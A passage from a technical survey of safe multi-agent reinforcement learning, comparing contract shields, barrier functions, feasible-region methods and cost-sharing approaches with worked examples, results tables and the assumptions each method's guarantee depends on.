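A and B can rely on each other without circular reasoning because the guarantee follows by induction. No obligation is broken at the start, and if none is broken up to some step, the masks permit only actions that keep them all at the next step, so the agents never break one. In the corridor schedule, each robot could keep its promise whatever the other did, but the method also handles cases where an agent can keep its promise only if its teammates keep theirs. Adalat and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, which puts the agents in a fixed order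 and lets each rely only on those before it.

In Pressure Plate, one of their test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back, much like the Mars rover with its return policy. The runner can't safely go through either door if the plate holders may leave at any time, but its mask can allow it through if both promise to stay until it reaches the goal.

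A contract can also reduce reward. If B has nothing to carry for a while, A could cross every four steps, or 150 times in 600 steps, but the schedule limits it to 100. Adalat and colleagues therefore certify a library of contracts in advance. During training, a selection rule tries different contracts for blocks of episodes and favours those that yield higher team reward.

Adalat and colleagues prove that the library contains the best safe behaviour if one of its contracts permits an optimal policy. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that the agents will find that policy. They say that they have no convergence guarantee for the selection rule. The agents must also wait until an episode ends and the environment resets before they change contracts. If A had just entered the corridor and the team switched to a schedule that let B enter, both would obey the rules in force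 and still collide.

The experiments covered six tasks with two or three learning agents each, and every method trained for three runs of a million steps each. In three of the tasks, separate masks for the team's safety rule could not work. In the other three, the agents with contracts earned more reward than those with separate masks and nearly as much as a centrally controlled team with a shield.

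| Task | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe gap in a line of cars | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connecting routes on a grid | 4,097 | 81 |
| Trains on a single track | 4,097 | 337 |
| Collecting food together | 4,097 | 390 |
| Holding doors open (Pressure Plate) | 2 | 1 |
| Queueing in a warehouse | 1,369 | 16 |

Training with contracts took no longer than with ordinary shields, about 0.7 to 1 hour per run with one of the learning methods. That excludes building the library, which would be difficult for larger teams. If each agent has 64 candidate obligations, two agents have 4,096 possible contracts and five have about a billion. Each obligation also needs a small monitor that tracks whether the agent has kept it. With three monitor states per agent, ten agents multiply the number of states to check by 59,049.

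### Barrier functions

A shield for a finite model doesn't directly suit drones or cars, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. For these, control engineers use a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the states they count as safe. A controller keeps the system safe if its action u always satisfies

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all.

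Suppose h is the distance between a robot and a wall minus a required minimum, and α(h) is h per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 3 m/s when h is 3 metres, and at up to 0.5 m/s when h is half a metre. Under this limit, the distance never falls below the minimum. This argument assumes that the controller adjusts the speed continuously. If it did so only every two seconds, a robot could start with h at 3 metres and drive 6 metres towards the wall before the next adjustment.

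When two robots approach each other, the condition limits the sum of their speeds, so neither can check it alone. They can split the limit equally, but then each relies on the other to stay within its half. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) likewise notes that the condition on one agent's action depends on its neighbours' actions.

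Separate conditions for each pair of agents can also contradict one another. Suppose a robot in a narrow lane has 0.5 metres to spare in front and behind, and one robot approaches from the front and another from behind, each at 1 m/s. The condition for the robot in front requires it to back up at 0.5 m/s or more, and the condition for the one behind requires it to drive forward at 0.5 m/s or more, so no velocity satisfies both. Limits on braking and steering make such conflicts more likely.

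In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) instead use one barrier function that takes an agent's whole neighbourhood as input, however many neighbours it has. They prove that if such a function satisfies the barrier condition, it guarantees safety for a team of any size. By contrast, most bounds in decentralized learning theory get worse as agents are added.

But the function has to satisfy the condition in every relevant state, and such functions are hard to find by hand for complex vehicles. Zhang, So and colleagues train a neural network to serve as the barrier function, together with a control policy, by minimising violations of the condition in sampled states. They call the result a candidate barrier function. The 2023 paper also does not guarantee a valid function, because its theorem assumes one while its training procedure minimises an average loss.

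If a test of a million random states finds no violation of a safety condition, the true share of violating states could still be as high as three in a million, at 95% confidence. A swarm of 1,024 drones that checks the condition 20 times a second makes about 74 million checks per hour. Even if the drones met the same mix of states as in the test, the condition could fail up to about 220 times an hour. Not every failure would cause a collision, but a proof that relies on the condition could no longer rule one out.

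The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than for the guarantee. The policy was trained with 8 agents but controlled more than 1,000. It outperformed the best hand-designed barrier method by up to 20% with up to 256 agents, and leading reinforcement learning methods by up to 40% with 1,024. Its success rate was over 95% in crowded two-dimensional environments and over 55% in complex ones with nonlinear dynamics, where an earlier version succeeded less than 10% of the time. Some failures may be agents that stayed safe but didn't reach their goals, since a barrier condition doesn't drive agents toward their goals. In the earlier version, switching between a goal-seeking controller and a safe one sometimes caused deadlock.

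### Feasible regions

Some states break no safety rule but make a later violation unavoidable. For example, a car that drives at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit a wall 30 metres ahead. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) points out that most safe multi-agent methods ignore such states, and that it makes no sense to pursue reward in them.

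They require a constraint h(x) ≥ 0 to hold in every state x that the agents visit, which is a peak constraint. Here h could be the distance to the wall. To find the states from which the team can stay safe forever, the agents learn a separate safety policy and calculate its safety value:

V(x) = γₕ · min{h(x), V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state under the safety policy and γₕ is a discount factor below 1. If h is ever negative on the way, the negative value carries back to x, shrunk by discounting but still negative. V(x) is therefore zero or positive exactly when the safety policy keeps the team safe forever from x. The car 30 metres from the wall has a positive h but a negative V.

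Each agent also learns a task policy, which matches its safety policy where V is negative. Elsewhere, the agent takes the action with the highest reward among those that lead to another state where V isn't negative. The agents update one at a time, so each knows the others' current choices when it works out which of its own actions are safe. Its current action always remains permitted, so it always has at least one to choose from. With ten agents and five actions each, this requires comparing 50 actions per state instead of nearly 10 million joint actions.

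Li and Azizan prove that this method converges to a generalized Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many states and actions and both values and updates are exact. At this equilibrium, as with the Nash policies of Alatur and colleagues, no agent can raise the reward on its own while staying safe. The set of states known to be safe never shrinks during training, and a team that starts inside this set stays safe under every task policy that the updates produce.

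The equilibrium can still be poor. Suppose there is time for only one crossing of the corridor, and A's load is worth 1 while B's is worth 10. Both robots start by waiting. If A updates first, it decides to enter, and B then has to wait. A would lose 1 by waiting instead, and B can't enter without a collision, so the team stays at a reward of 1. If B updates first, the team earns 10. The method shuffles the order at random, so half the time it ends with a tenth of the possible reward. A rule that compares the rewards of two certified contracts could find the better arrangement, because switching contracts changes both robots' behaviour at once.

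The same weakness affects the safety policy. Suppose two robots hold a load that will fall unless both lift at the next step. If neither robot's initial policy is to lift, lifting alone doesn't help, so neither changes its policy. The method then classifies the state as unsafe, although the robots could have saved the load. Li and Azizan acknowledge that their method may not find the largest possible safe set, and they accept this because finding it would require searching over joint actions.

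Their deep version, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), replaces the exact values with neural networks. With continuous actions it can't list the safe ones, so it uses Lagrange multipliers to discourage the unsafe ones. Li and Azizan say it doesn't in general inherit the strict guarantees of the exact algorithm. They tested it on six tasks, made by dividing each of three simulated robots among two to four agents in two ways, and ran five random seeds per task. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, the two deep methods of Gu and colleagues, and its constraint violations were as low or lower by the end of training. But in the two tasks with a running robot called HalfCheetah, it first learned to run faster than the speed limit and slowed down only later, whereas the exact algorithm would never leave a safe set it had already found.

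*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) also aims for zero violations but avoids multipliers, which can make training unstable when the permitted violation is zero. Its method, Def-MARL, uses the epigraph form. The team sets a target for the task and minimises the larger of the worst constraint violation and the shortfall from the target. It then looks for the highest target at which neither is positive. In the earlier speed example, where the reward is 10v − v² and the limit is v ≤ 2, the team can meet a target of 16 at a speed of 2, but it would have to exceed the limit to meet a target of 17.

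The paper proves that each agent can solve its part of this problem separately. In simulations with one fixed set of hyperparameters, Def-MARL was about as safe as the most cautious of the other methods and performed about as well as those that broke the constraints. It also controlled small Crazyflie drones. The theorem covers only how the agents divide the problem, so the evidence that the trained policies are safe comes from these tests.

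### Sharing the blame for a violation

Many agent teams still learn with cost budgets, and some recent improvements do not strengthen the safety guarantee. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) uses graph neural networks so that policies trained in small teams also work in larger ones, but its constraints still limit expected cumulative costs. *SafeDiSTL* also keeps the cost budget and changes how agents learn from a shared violation.

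The method expresses the team's constraint in signal temporal logic, which gives each episode a safety margin rather than just a pass or fail. It scores each episode by its worst violation. Whenever a violation exceeds the episode's previous worst, the method divides the increase among the agents according to how strongly each agent's current action affects the margin. It calculates these effects by differentiating through a simulator.

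For example, suppose three robots push a package and its overlap with an obstacle grows from 2 cm to 5 cm. If the robots' influences are in the ratio 6:3:1, their costs are 5.4, 2.7 and 0.9, which average to the 3 cm increase. But the calculation ignores the direction of the influence, so a robot that pushes the package away from the obstacle can receive as high a cost as one that pushes it closer. And because only a new worst violation adds cost, a team that has hit an obstacle once can hit it just as hard again without adding any cost.

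In the package task, a run counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal and keeps the required distance from obstacles throughout.

| Obstacles | Safe successes, SafeDiSTL | Safe successes, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Runs within the constraint, SafeDiSTL | Runs within the constraint, MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 82.0% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 55.4% | 22.8% |
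| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 17.4% | 21.2% |

Dividing the cost clearly helped here. With one obstacle and the same cost shared equally, safe successes fell to 0.2%, or to 5.6% with a different rule for updating the multiplier. But with three obstacles, SafeDiSTL broke the constraint in more than four out of five runs, too often for any operator to treat it as a safety guarantee.

In a traffic task, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as an unconstrained method, and the central area was overloaded for 0.3% as much time. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian completed 48% and 43% as many trips. Dividing the same cost equally among agents did at least as well as SafeDiSTL on trips, with 79% as many as the unconstrained method and 0.5% as much overload time. The improvement in traffic therefore seems to come from basing the cost on the worst violation rather than from how SafeDiSTL divides that cost among agents.

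### What has to be true instead

SafeDiSTL needs a differentiable simulator, or many extra simulations to estimate the same influences, and it does not guarantee that any run will be safe. The methods in the table do guarantee safe runs, but under their own conditions instead of those of the convergence theorems.

| Method | Model | Sensing | Start | Fallback | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
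| Separate shields | Every possible next state | Enough for an agent to work out its mask | In the certified set | An action that is safe whatever the others do | May do anything in the model |
| Contract shields | Every possible next state, and whether each obligation holds | Enough to work out the mask under the current contract | In the certified set at every reset | At least one permitted action for each agent | Keep their obligations |
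| Barrier functions | Equations of motion and limits on the controls | Neighbours and obstacles, early enough to react | Where h is not negative | A possible action that satisfies the condition | Satisfy their own conditions |
| Exact algorithm of Li and Azizan | Exact transitions | The full state | In the safe set found so far | The safety policy | Follow the joint policy |

A small error in the model can make the corridor schedule unsafe, because the schedule assumes that a crossing never takes longer than planned. If A slips and loses one step, B enters on time and they collide. If the model allows for one lost step per crossing, the robots have to enter four steps apart, which reduces the number of crossings from 200 to 150. If the delay has no upper limit, no fixed schedule is safe, so each robot must be able to see whether the corridor is empty.

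Zhang, So and colleagues assume that agents can sense far enough ahead that some action can still keep an agent safe once it detects an obstacle. Two cars heading toward each other, each travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², need 80 metres between them to stop. On a wet road that halves their braking, they need 160 metres, so a sensor with a range of 100 metres is sufficient only on a dry road. Li and Azizan's policies take the full state as input, so their method still assumes global observability.

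A fallback that works in one state may not work in another. Waiting is safe at the end of the corridor but impossible inside it. A drone can hover to avoid a collision until its battery runs out, so hovering would be certified as a safe fallback under a model that leaves out the battery, even though it eventually fails. The safe start matters too, because none of these methods can keep a team safe if it starts too close to danger.

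Contracts also make each agent depend on its teammates. With separate masks, A never enters the corridor, so nothing B does there can harm it. Under the schedule, A enters because the contract requires B to wait. If a fault or an attacker disables B's mask, the two can collide even though A has followed the schedule. A sensor at the corridor entrance that lets A check for B would reduce this dependence, but A can't stop once inside, so it would still rely on B to stay out for the next two steps.
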